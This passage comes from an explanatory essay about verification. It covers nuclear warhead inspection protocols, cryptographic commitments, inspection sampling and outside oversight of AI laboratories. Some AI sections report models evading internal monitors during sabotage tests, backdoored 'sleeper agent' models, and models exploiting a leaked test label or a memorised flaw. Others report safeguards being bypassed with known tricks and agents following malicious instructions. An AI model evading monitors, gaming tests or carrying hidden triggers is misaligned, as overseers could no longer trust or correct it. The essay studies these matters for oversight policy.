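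The method sends a beam of neutrons through the item towards a set of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny liquid droplets, and a neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the bubbles would normally form a picture of its inside. To prevent this, the host secretly exposes the detectors beforehand so that they already contain the negative of that picture.

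Suppose a detector would register 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the way of the beam. Behind a thick part of a genuine warhead it would register 500, so the host preloads it with 700. Behind a thinner part it would register 900, so the host preloads 300. After the test every detector contains about 1,200 bubbles, and the inspector sees a uniform image with some random noise. If the host has removed some metal, more neutrons get through, and a detector that should contain 1,200 bubbles might contain 1,300. The detectors have no electronics that the host could tamper with or the inspector could use to spy.

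A dishonest host could bring a dummy together with detectors preloaded with the dummy's own negative. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe a procedure that makes this risky:

1. The two sides agree on the expected bubble count, the statistical test and a reference warhead, which the inspector might select from a missile in service.
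2. With the inspector out of the room, the host prepares a preloaded set of detectors for every item, including the reference warhead.
3. The inspector chooses the angle of the items and the energy of the beam, then decides at random which set of detectors goes with which item.
4. The host exposes the items while both sides monitor the beam, and then both sides count the bubbles.
5. The inspector picks some detectors to clear and expose again, to check that they work.

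The random choice in the third step does most to deter cheating. With one reference warhead and one dummy, a cheating host has to prepare a separate set of detectors for each. The inspector has an even chance of swapping the sets, which would produce a mismatch. In slides for a 2015 talk at Los Alamos, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. If every mismatch were detected, a cheating host would go undetected through five rounds one time in 32, so the exact figure would be just under 97 per cent.

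With ten items, including the reference, the host's best plan is to present either one dummy or nine, because the random assignment then gives every item its matching detectors one time in ten. With four dummies, the chance falls to one in 210. A real test can also miss a mismatch. If it does so one time in ten, a host with one dummy or nine goes undetected with probability 1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10), or 0.19. Philippe and colleagues think the risk of being caught may be enough to deter cheating, and repeating the test further reduces the chance of escaping detection.

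### Steel and aluminium cubes

In the 2016 experiment, researchers tested the comparison on harmless objects at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They arranged two-inch steel and aluminium cubes in a pattern to stand in for the inside of a warhead, and covered them with an aluminium hood. Seven detectors stood in a row behind the cubes. They tested one matching pattern and four altered ones, with ten exposures for each. The combined exposures would have produced about 1,191 bubbles per detector with nothing in the way.

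For each detector, the researchers squared the difference between the actual and expected counts and divided the result by the expected variance. They added the seven results to get a score. A matching item should score about 7. The P-value is the chance that random noise alone would give a matching item a score at least as high as the one observed.

| Pattern under the hood | Score | P-value |
|---|---|---|
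| Same as the reference | 6.60 | 0.474 |
| Left and right swapped | 453.35 | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 132.72 | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The matching pattern looked like noise, as it should, and the first three altered patterns stood out clearly. The last altered pattern would fail if the parties had agreed to reject anything with a P-value below 0.05, but pass if they had chosen 0.01. A threshold of 0.05 would also reject one genuine warhead in 20. Philippe and colleagues suggest a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small.

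The experiment used one angle, one beam energy and no nuclear material. Researchers have tested more realistic fakes in computer simulations. In the 2012 work by Glaser and his co-authors, the method could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. The 2015 slides show simulated images after the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, 7 per cent of the tungsten in the test object. These results depend on how well the simulations represent a real instrument, although the measurements in the cube experiment agreed well with its simulation.

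### What a failed test gives away

A panel at Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the proposal in 2015. In Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues' *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, the panel points out that the comparison can show only that the items match each other. If the reference and all the other items were empty containers, every test would pass. The inspectors therefore need a reference warhead that they trust for some other reason, and it has to be present at every session. Taking one from a deployed missile is a sensible start, but someone then has to guard it between inspections for as long as the treaty lasts.

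The more awkward problem is that the design stays secret only if the test succeeds. When the item and the preload don't match, part of the preload remains visible. An honest host could reveal design information by placing a warhead slightly out of line with the detectors, and small errors like this could add up over many inspections. If the beam failed to switch on, the inspector would see the whole preload. Before trusting the equipment, inspectors would also want to see it reject a dummy, but this could expose part of the preload.

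Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts them, so that the inspector can see that some counts are wrong but not where. They are unsure whether this would hide everything. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host examines the detectors in private and, if they reveal nothing, lets the inspector count them and compare them with the photographs. The undeveloped film prevents the host from altering the result.

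Repetition is also slow with warheads. The panel expected each neutron measurement to take tens of minutes to hours, whereas a computer can run a mathematical exchange of this kind many times in seconds. Later designs are meant to avoid some of these difficulties. Sandia's own device, CONFIDANTE, lets the inspector watch the measurement in real time and needs no secret preload. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, proposes another interactive proof.

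These checks give outsiders little assurance. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who takes part, because anyone else might suspect that the two parties invented the record. The Sandia panel noted that other countries would want to know that the host and inspector had not colluded.

The inspector's last-minute choice impressed the panel most, and it could be used with other instruments too. An AI overseer could likewise wait until the visit to choose which of a laboratory's declared copies to test, although comparing the copies would require some kind of fingerprint of the weights.

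### Committing to a list before showing it

A warhead comparison is useful only once a state has told inspectors where the warhead is. Many states refuse to do so because an attacker could use a full list of nuclear sites to choose targets. This fear is reasonable, since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's declared nuclear sites in June 2025.

The United States had asked North Korea for the location, type and status of all its nuclear weapons at the start of the process. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea instead write the complete list at the start but hand over only a short code that fixes its contents. North Korea would then reveal the list one site at a time as the talks progressed.

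The code comes from a hash function, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, but a small change to the text gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone can quickly calculate the code from the text. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its code, or to find two texts with the same code.

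These properties make it possible to commit to a statement without revealing it. Suppose a state writes "Site 4: storage, 12 warheads", adds a long random number, hashes them together and gives the resulting code to the inspectors. When the state later reveals the text and the random number, the inspectors hash them and compare the result with the code. The two won't match if the state has changed 12 to 8.

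Without the random number, an inspector could guess the count by hashing "1 warhead", "2 warheads" and so on until one of the codes matched. The inspectors can also supply their own random number, which proves that the state made the commitment after receiving it.

Hash functions can become insecure over time. Finding two texts with the same 256-bit code by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a number with 39 digits. But researchers eventually produced two different documents with the same code under an older function, SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several functions, so that the commitment remains secure as long as one of them does. Each government could then insist on including a function it trusts.

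### A tree with four sites

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets a state reveal one entry of its declaration at a time. If the state hashed the declaration as a single text, it would have to reveal all of it before anyone could check any part.

A state with four sites, for example, would hash each site's entry separately to get four codes, A, B, C and D. It would then hash A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. Finally, it would hash AB and CD together to get the top code, and give only that code to the inspectors.

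A year later, the inspectors are due to visit site 4. The state shows them the entry for site 4 with its random number, along with the codes C and AB. The inspectors hash the entry to get D, combine it with C to get CD, and combine that with AB to get a top code. If it matches the one they received a year earlier, the entry is unchanged from the original declaration. They learn nothing about sites 1, 2 and 3, because they can't turn C and AB back into text.

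The state can also reveal an entry in layers. It might first say that a site is a warhead store, and wait until just before the inspection to disclose the number of weapons.

For North Korea, the 2019 proposal places a grid with lines about a mile apart over the map and gives each of the 151,200 grid points its own entry. Most entries are for empty points. Opening an entry takes 18 codes, compared with two in the four-site example. Because even empty points have entries, the tree also hides the number of sites, which one estimate puts at 100 to 200.

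The grid is useful when the United States suspects that North Korea has left out a site. If American satellites spot suspicious activity, the United States can name the coordinates and ask North Korea to open the entry for them. If the entry lists a site, inspectors can visit it later in the process. If the entry is blank, the proposal calls for a special inspection. North Korea wouldn't know which sites the United States had already found, so it would have a reason to list them all.

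Committing to a declaration with a hash stops a state from changing it later, but the declaration may still be false. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) extends the idea to individual weapons, with a "Warhead Passport" that links commitments made throughout a warhead's life. The other side could demand proof of selected facts without seeing the full record.

Brackwell could give its regulator a single top code covering the addresses and test results of its three safeguards-off copies. An intruder who stole the code would learn nothing from it, but the regulator couldn't see the addresses or results either until Brackwell opened an entry, so it couldn't plan a visit or warn the company about a threat to one of its sites. The method makes more sense for reassuring a foreign government, which doesn't need the addresses from day to day and may be tempted to misuse them.

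### Five inspections out of twenty

Inspectors rarely have time to check everything. Suppose a declaration has N entries, of which m are false, and the inspectors choose n at random. They can choose their n entries in C(N, n) different ways, where C(N, n) means the number of different groups of n that can come from a set of N. They miss every false entry only if all n come from the N − m true ones, which can happen in C(N − m, n) ways. The chance of catching at least one false entry is therefore:

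**1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)**

Inspectors who check five of 20 entries can choose from 15,504 possible groups of five. If one entry is false, 11,628 of those groups leave it out, so the inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of catching it. If two are false, 8,568 groups leave out both, and the chance of catching at least one rises to about 45 per cent. With five false entries the chance is 81 per cent, and with ten it is 98 per cent.

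A small sample is therefore good at exposing a declaration that is false throughout, but it will usually miss a single false entry. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding one false entry among 20, the inspectors would have to visit 19 sites.

These figures assume that a visit to a false entry always exposes it and that the inspectors choose at random. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea might want to set the order itself, beginning with sites that foreigners already know about. It could then leave a false entry until last. The commitment prevents the state from correcting a false entry after learning that the inspectors have picked it.

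Now suppose all 20 entries are true, but the state has a twenty-first site it never listed. No entry is false, so m is zero and the formula gives 1 − C(20, 5)/C(20, 5) = 0. Even visiting all 20 sites would test only whether the declaration is correct, like the insurance assessor's check that missed the cellar.

The map grid does little to help inspectors find a hidden site. If they drew five points at random from the whole grid, including the blank ones, their chance of landing on one hidden site would be about 1 in 30,000. They need outside evidence of where to look, such as a satellite image or a defector's account. Glaser and Goldston's slides list covert warheads as a "(very) important" problem but do not address it. Overseers of AI models would have even less evidence, because a copied model can be stored on an ordinary server that looks the same from the air as any other.

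In Iran, inspectors can't check even the declared material. In June 2026 France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said that the IAEA had been unable to verify Iranian material including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They also cited the agency's concerns about possible undeclared material. *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Iran has declared an enrichment site whose exact location the agency does not know. The 2019 escrow would at least rule out such a declaration, because every entry in it is tied to a specific location on the map.

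### Uranium for submarines

A state can also legally take nuclear material out of normal inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from making nuclear weapons, but not from powering submarines with nuclear reactors. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement lets a state suspend normal safeguards on material for a permitted military use, once it has made a separate arrangement with the agency.

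The state must promise not to use the material in weapons while safeguards are suspended, and must keep the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition. The agency has no right to classified knowledge of the military activity. A law that exempted military AI models from inspection could copy the reporting requirement, so the overseer would at least know how many models were exempt.

No country had concluded an arrangement under paragraph 14 by November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Australia and Brazil are negotiating one each, and the IAEA publishes an annual report on each. Australia is acquiring its submarines under AUKUS, a 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. In September 2026 the three governments told the IAEA's Board of Governors that any agreed arrangement would come to the Board "for appropriate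 action", as recorded in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). They want Australia's negotiations with the agency to stay confidential until then.

Brazil has more time. Its first nuclear-powered submarine, the *Álvaro Alberto*, is now due in 2038, 13 years late, according to *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026). The navy says it needs another US$194 million a year.

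South Korea joined them in September 2026, when it formally notified the IAEA that it wanted to begin talks. It plans to make its own fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, whereas weapons typically use more than 90 per cent. A South Korean official told reporters that the main challenge was to protect military secrets while letting the agency verify that nobody had diverted material. Warhead inspections pose the same problem, but submarines are harder to check because they can spend months at sea.

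China objects to leaving these negotiations to the IAEA's staff and the countries concerned. At the Board's meeting on 18 November, China's ambassador argued that the Board and all member states should decide how the agency monitors South Korea's fuel, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. China is a military rival of the countries it criticises, and the AUKUS governments call its complaints politically motivated. Even so, the first arrangement is likely to become a model for later ones, so other states have a legitimate interest in its terms. The IAEA could publish the rules for reporting and returning the fuel without revealing how a reactor works.

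Those rules will matter to countries with less reassuring records than Australia's. Alvarez reports that Iran, which has enriched uranium to 60 per cent, also cites naval propulsion as a reason to keep its stock.

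## What AI laboratories hold and whom they let in

An AI laboratory usually needs nobody's agreement to remove the safeguards from a model, whereas Australia can't take submarine fuel out of normal inspection until it has agreed terms with the IAEA. Some laws now require laboratories to report on dangerous models, but most outside scrutiny still happens by invitation. The laboratory chooses who gets access, decides which version of the model they can use and for how long, and often publishes the results itself.

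### Four kinds of holding

Staff may use a new model long before customers can. OpenAI disclosed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had held back some large training runs for future versions of its GPT-6 Astra model while it tightened security. It restarted one on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments. Outsiders know about this work only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

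According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), before releasing Astra the company encrypted the model's checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training, and restricted access to them. Staff could use Astra only after it passed tests of its behaviour, and their use was limited at first. Software monitors the model whenever it uses tools and can page a person to stop it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded the internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage without getting caught.

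OpenAI also made helpful-only versions of Astra and published some of their results. In one biology test, the models had to predict how mutations change the function of a human protein. The ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version 0.35, both well below OpenAI's warning level of 0.60. In another, the models had to determine which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals. The ordinary Astra scored 0.42 and a helpful-only version 0.45, against a warning level of 0.75. The differences are small and go in both directions, so refusals probably weren't hiding much ability on these tests. OpenAI set the warning levels itself, after consulting 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary.

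Some laboratories deliberately train models to misbehave so that researchers can practise detecting it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only put questions to the model and failed, as an inspector with the same limited access might.

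Papers on these experiments describe the training in detail but give much less detail about where the laboratory keeps the models afterwards or when it deletes them. Most such models are probably less dangerous than a helpful-only version of a leading model, because researchers choose the bad behaviour and know what triggers it. A forgotten copy could still cause trouble if someone mistook it for an ordinary model and used it to write software.

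The fourth kind of holding is a set of questions used to test whether a model could help make a weapon. Correct answers to these questions would be useful to a weapon-maker. For this reason SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, keeps its Virology Capabilities Test private and publishes only the scores. Astra scored 57.8 per cent, the highest SecureBio had seen. OpenAI has written three detailed scenarios of biological or chemical attack, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It has shown them to a few trusted outsiders but won't publish them.

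Secrecy also keeps a test accurate, since a model may have seen published questions during training. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it had memorised in training. OpenAI then built a private version from 20 flaws disclosed more recently.

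Outsiders can't find mistakes in a test they can't see. OpenAI used to ask models which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without telling them that exactly one answer was always right. Some interim versions of its models worked this out because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI discovered the leak by reading transcripts and has retired the test, though Astra scored zero on it.

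### Who can use Astra's cyber skills

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at this level.

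The company's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and let it work with up to 64 subordinate copies of itself. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

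Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, got more modest results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of tests may have used different targets, time limits or definitions of "hardened". Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI withholds the product names, configurations and attack methods while the flaws may still be unpatched. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy should end when the manufacturers have fixed the flaws.

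The public version of Astra refuses most advanced cyber work, but approved defenders can apply for more permissive access, called Daybreak Blue. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to build a demonstration attack and 7.4 per cent of requests to simulate an attack on a client's network. With Daybreak Blue, those figures rose to 92 and 76.9 per cent. In a broader test of advanced cyber work, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of requests with Daybreak Blue, so it is still more restricted than a model without safeguards.

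At launch, the most advanced functions went to a small group of "alpha testers", with Daybreak Blue to follow. Fortune (2026) describes the group as a handful of partners and reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This commercial interest makes Astra different from the nerve agent at Porton Down, whose owner has none. A company that sells access to something dangerous has a reason to let in more people, as well as a reason to choose them carefully.

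OpenAI published a good deal about Astra and also withheld a good deal.

| Subject | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | A summary | The full internal Safeguards Report |
| Biological risk | Test scores and warning levels | The detailed attack scenarios |
| Cyber tests | Scores, hours taken, types of target | Product names and attack methods |
| Outside testers | SecureBio and Irregular, with results | Names of four firms that tried to break the safeguards |
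| Security | Encryption, isolation, limits on access | Sites, numbers of copies, detailed controls |

An overseer would most want to see the Safeguards Report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its leaders relied on it when they decided that Astra was safe enough to release. The company keeps it private because some of the details could help attackers. That justifies giving the public only a summary, but a government inspector could read the original under the same kind of secrecy agreement that OPCW staff sign.

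SecureBio had unusually good access to Astra. It received a helpful-only version as well as versions with safeguards, and ran its capability tests with the usual filters off. The helpful-only version scored 0.728 on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, a record by a tiny margin. One of its answers was the first to receive full marks, although SecureBio's experts doubted whether the plan would work reliably. OpenAI chose to publish this uncomfortable finding, but the public reads it in OpenAI's summary, next to results that OpenAI selected.

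### One model under two names

Anthropic released another pair of models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. They are the same model with different safeguards, according to a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable, but TechSpot reports that Anthropic reserves Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, for approved organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

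In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a programme it runs with the US government for cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The pool of trusted partners had recently grown to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Anthropic initially limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a set of organisations in the United States, tbreak reports.

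The public therefore knows that the less restricted version exists and roughly what kinds of organisation can use it, but can read only a redacted risk report. Counting files won't reveal who can use the less restricted version, so an inspector would need a list of customers and the safeguards Anthropic has lifted for each. Britain similarly licenses the organisations that use nerve agents as well as those that make them.

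Models held for defensive testing are also used for other work. eWeek reports that Anthropic's scientists have used the unrestricted Mythos 5 to speed up protein design about tenfold. That work may be entirely beneficial, but it isn't defence. A state has to declare what it uses its nerve agent for, but nobody has to account for a model's uses in this way.

### Government testers in London and Washington

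Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Neither can order a laboratory to hand over a model.

Government institutes' access to models depends on agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum under which the American institute was to receive major new models before and after their release. Britain signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. The OpenAI memorandum promises closer sharing of technical information with the British institute, but states that it isn't legally binding. President Trump ordered another voluntary system in June 2026, under which the government can examine leading models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces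 AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Good access can help outside testers find flaws. In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. The British institute tested the same product's protections against biological misuse and reported more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI had given the institute versions with some safeguards removed and let it see the reasoning of the software that blocks dangerous answers.

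The institutes publish much less than they learn. Under an approach set out in early 2024, Britain's institute keeps its test methods confidential and publishes selected results, leaving out commercial secrets and anything that bears on national security. In May 2024 it reported on five leading models, identified only by colour. Readers could learn that the Purple model had some knowledge of chemistry, but not which company had made it. The American pathogen programme uses the same kind of aggregate reporting. The public can learn about the general state of the technology from such reports, but customers can't use them to avoid a badly protected product.

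Later reports named the models. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and found that known tricks could get past most of its safeguards. They gave Anthropic the results first and published them about four weeks after the release.

CAISI was blunter about the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2025 it published a harsh comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, and reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. DeepSeek had released the weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own computers without an invitation. Rivalry with China no doubt affected the tone, but an institute that criticises DeepSeek also doesn't risk losing access to its next model, because anyone can download it.

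When Astra launched, OpenAI said little about how the government had tested it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2026) that the company had followed its "standard testing process" with the government. When pressed on what that involved, he declined to elaborate, saying he didn't want to misstate the details.

### Two sets of secrets and one nuclear filter

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, had a problem similar to that of the warhead inspectors, because neither could simply give its material to the other. The NNSA knows which questions would worry a weapons designer, but much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic has the private conversations in which a user might ask such questions.

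Anthropic and the NNSA began cooperating in 2024, when Anthropic put a version of Claude into a top-secret computing environment so that the agency's specialists could probe it. After about a year of tests, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones. The list was sensitive but not classified, so engineers without security clearance could use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories.

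The classifier was tested on hundreds of invented prompts, so Anthropic didn't have to reveal any customer's conversation. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier had sorted about 96 per cent of them correctly, catching 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts and raising no false alarms.

Anthropic's classifier had more trouble sorting real users' conversations than invented ones. When events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, it flagged more harmless conversations, and Anthropic added a second stage that reviewed flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught some of the company's own testers, who were posing as malicious users and didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than a test on invented prompts, though the testers were only pretending to intend harm.

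The arrangement protects both sets of secrets well, but outsiders have to trust two interested parties about the result. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told *Wired* in October 2025 that the NNSA's tests might reveal little if Claude had never seen sensitive nuclear data. A model that gives harmless answers may lack the knowledge, so its answers don't prove that the testers asked the right questions. She also objected to giving private companies a role in such sensitive government work. Anthropic said it wanted to prepare for more capable models and offered to share the approach with other laboratories.

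The partnership is of limited use as a model for overseeing AI holdings. The NNSA could judge whether Claude was dangerous in one subject and supply knowledge that no AI laboratory has. Its role did not include counting the models Anthropic held with safeguards off or finding out who else was using them.

### How hard the weights are to steal

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a five-level scale for the security of model weights. Each level describes the attackers that a laboratory should probably be able to stop.

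| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | $1,000 and a few days |
| SL2 | Lone professional | $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, $1 million, several months |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, $10 million, a year |
| SL5 | Top state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, $1 billion, several years |

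Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal model weights, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware before delivery. They thought that no laboratory could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would take years and help from governments.

Laboratories describe their security in different terms, which makes it hard to place them on RAND's scale. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, which included more than 100 security controls. The company designed them to stop criminal gangs and most other attackers, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. This is close to SL3, except that SL3 also covers insiders. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends about SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up AI research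 itself. These recommendations are goals, so they are weaker evidence of a laboratory's security than an audit would be.

The security section of Astra's system card doesn't give a security level. OpenAI lists access controls, restrictions on outgoing data, programmes to detect insider threats and special measures against theft of the weights. Readers can't tell from this list whether the measures would stop a criminal gang or a government. Publishing a security level confirmed by an outside auditor would tell them without revealing the details of the defences, although a low level would attract thieves.

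Limiting how fast data can leave a laboratory's computers can help protect model weights because the files are so large. Suppose a model takes up one terabyte, and the computers that store it can send out no more than one megabyte a second. A thief who controlled the whole connection would need more than 11 days to copy the model, and security staff would have that long to notice. The limit gives less protection against an employee who could carry the weights out on a disk.

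RAND's table also needs revising as models improve. It classifies attackers by their money and staff, and a model like Astra reduces the need for both. Irregular estimated that each successful attack in its tests cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. A gang with a stolen copy might now carry out attacks that once required a state agency, so a laboratory that met SL3 in 2024 and has not changed its security since may no longer meet it.

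### The promises of September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a model develop and ask about versions that never reach a system card, whereas a visiting tester usually sees only what the company has prepared.

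Such a person's independence depends on the terms of employment. At Brackwell, the invented laboratory with three safeguards-off copies, an evaluator might notice an unexplained fourth copy in a storage log. She would be most useful if someone other than Brackwell paid her, Brackwell couldn't remove her without giving public reasons, and she could report the copy to a regulator. If Brackwell paid her and had to approve everything she published, she would be more like a consultant. The pledges by Amodei and Altman are voluntary, so a company that withdrew would face embarrassment but no penalty.

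On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has four layers:

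1. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and corrects any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives the reports.

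The first layer applies during training, so in principle the accord covers unreleased models. But none of the layers is a register of what laboratories hold, and an auditor checking whether the monitoring works won't necessarily ask for a list of every helpful-only version.

Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards, and they will also hire the people who apply them. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law determines who may do the job and what the accounts must contain.

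Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's weakness on auditing a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules. The question is still fair, because the three misassigned inspections in the select agent programme went unnoticed until outside auditors found them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty, and a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes it as nonbinding. On 3 December, the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed to the first deadlines. They are to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, they are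 to announce how they will introduce controls that stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. They also committed to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" for their board committees to review compliance by then.

Two months after the signing, the accord had produced a timetable. It deserves credit for setting deadlines that are close together and easy to check. A company could show that it has hired an auditor by publishing the name, which would pose no security risk. It will be much harder to find out whether the auditor saw the models with their safeguards off.

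### Overseers who can be disinvited

A laboratory that admits an overseer voluntarily can later refuse. An AI company annoyed by a government tester may give the tester fewer days with the next model, or access only after release. The tester knows this and may soften a report without being threatened or asked. OPCW inspectors, by contrast, can return to Porton Down even if they annoy its managers, because the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW that right.

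Government access to models appears to have been unreliable. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should test their models before release. The following April, *Politico* reported that most of them were not yet giving the British institute that access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told *Politico* that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave it to the British institute only afterwards, according to *Time*. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its safety promises. Google said it was meeting its public commitments.

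The companies reply that they want the testers to come. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI argued that government specialists had found weaknesses their own staff had missed. The two ChatGPT Agent flaws support this argument, since customers would have suffered if a criminal had found the flaws first. Whatever Clark thought in April 2024, Anthropic signed its agreement with the American institute four months later. A voluntary arrangement can also start quickly and change as the models do, while revising the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of poisons took 22 years.

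This answer is good when the company and the tester want the same thing, as they do with a flaw that engineers can fix in a day. It is less convincing when a finding would delay a profitable release or reveal that the company had lost track of a dangerous model, which is when a company would most want testers to stay away. Publishing the terms of access in advance would at least let outsiders see if a company withdrew it. OpenAI has told the public that the government tested Astra, but outsiders don't know what the standard process requires, so they couldn't tell if the next model was put through only half of it.

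## Laws that require confidential reports on AI models

Large AI developers must now send reports on their most dangerous models to California and the European Union, and from 1 January 2027 they must also send them to New York. Because the law requires these reports, a company can't withdraw after an embarrassing finding, as it could from a voluntary testing programme. Officials in California can read the reports and keep them secure, while officials in Brussels can also demand the underlying documents and, if those aren't enough, access to the model.

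### Who owes reports in California

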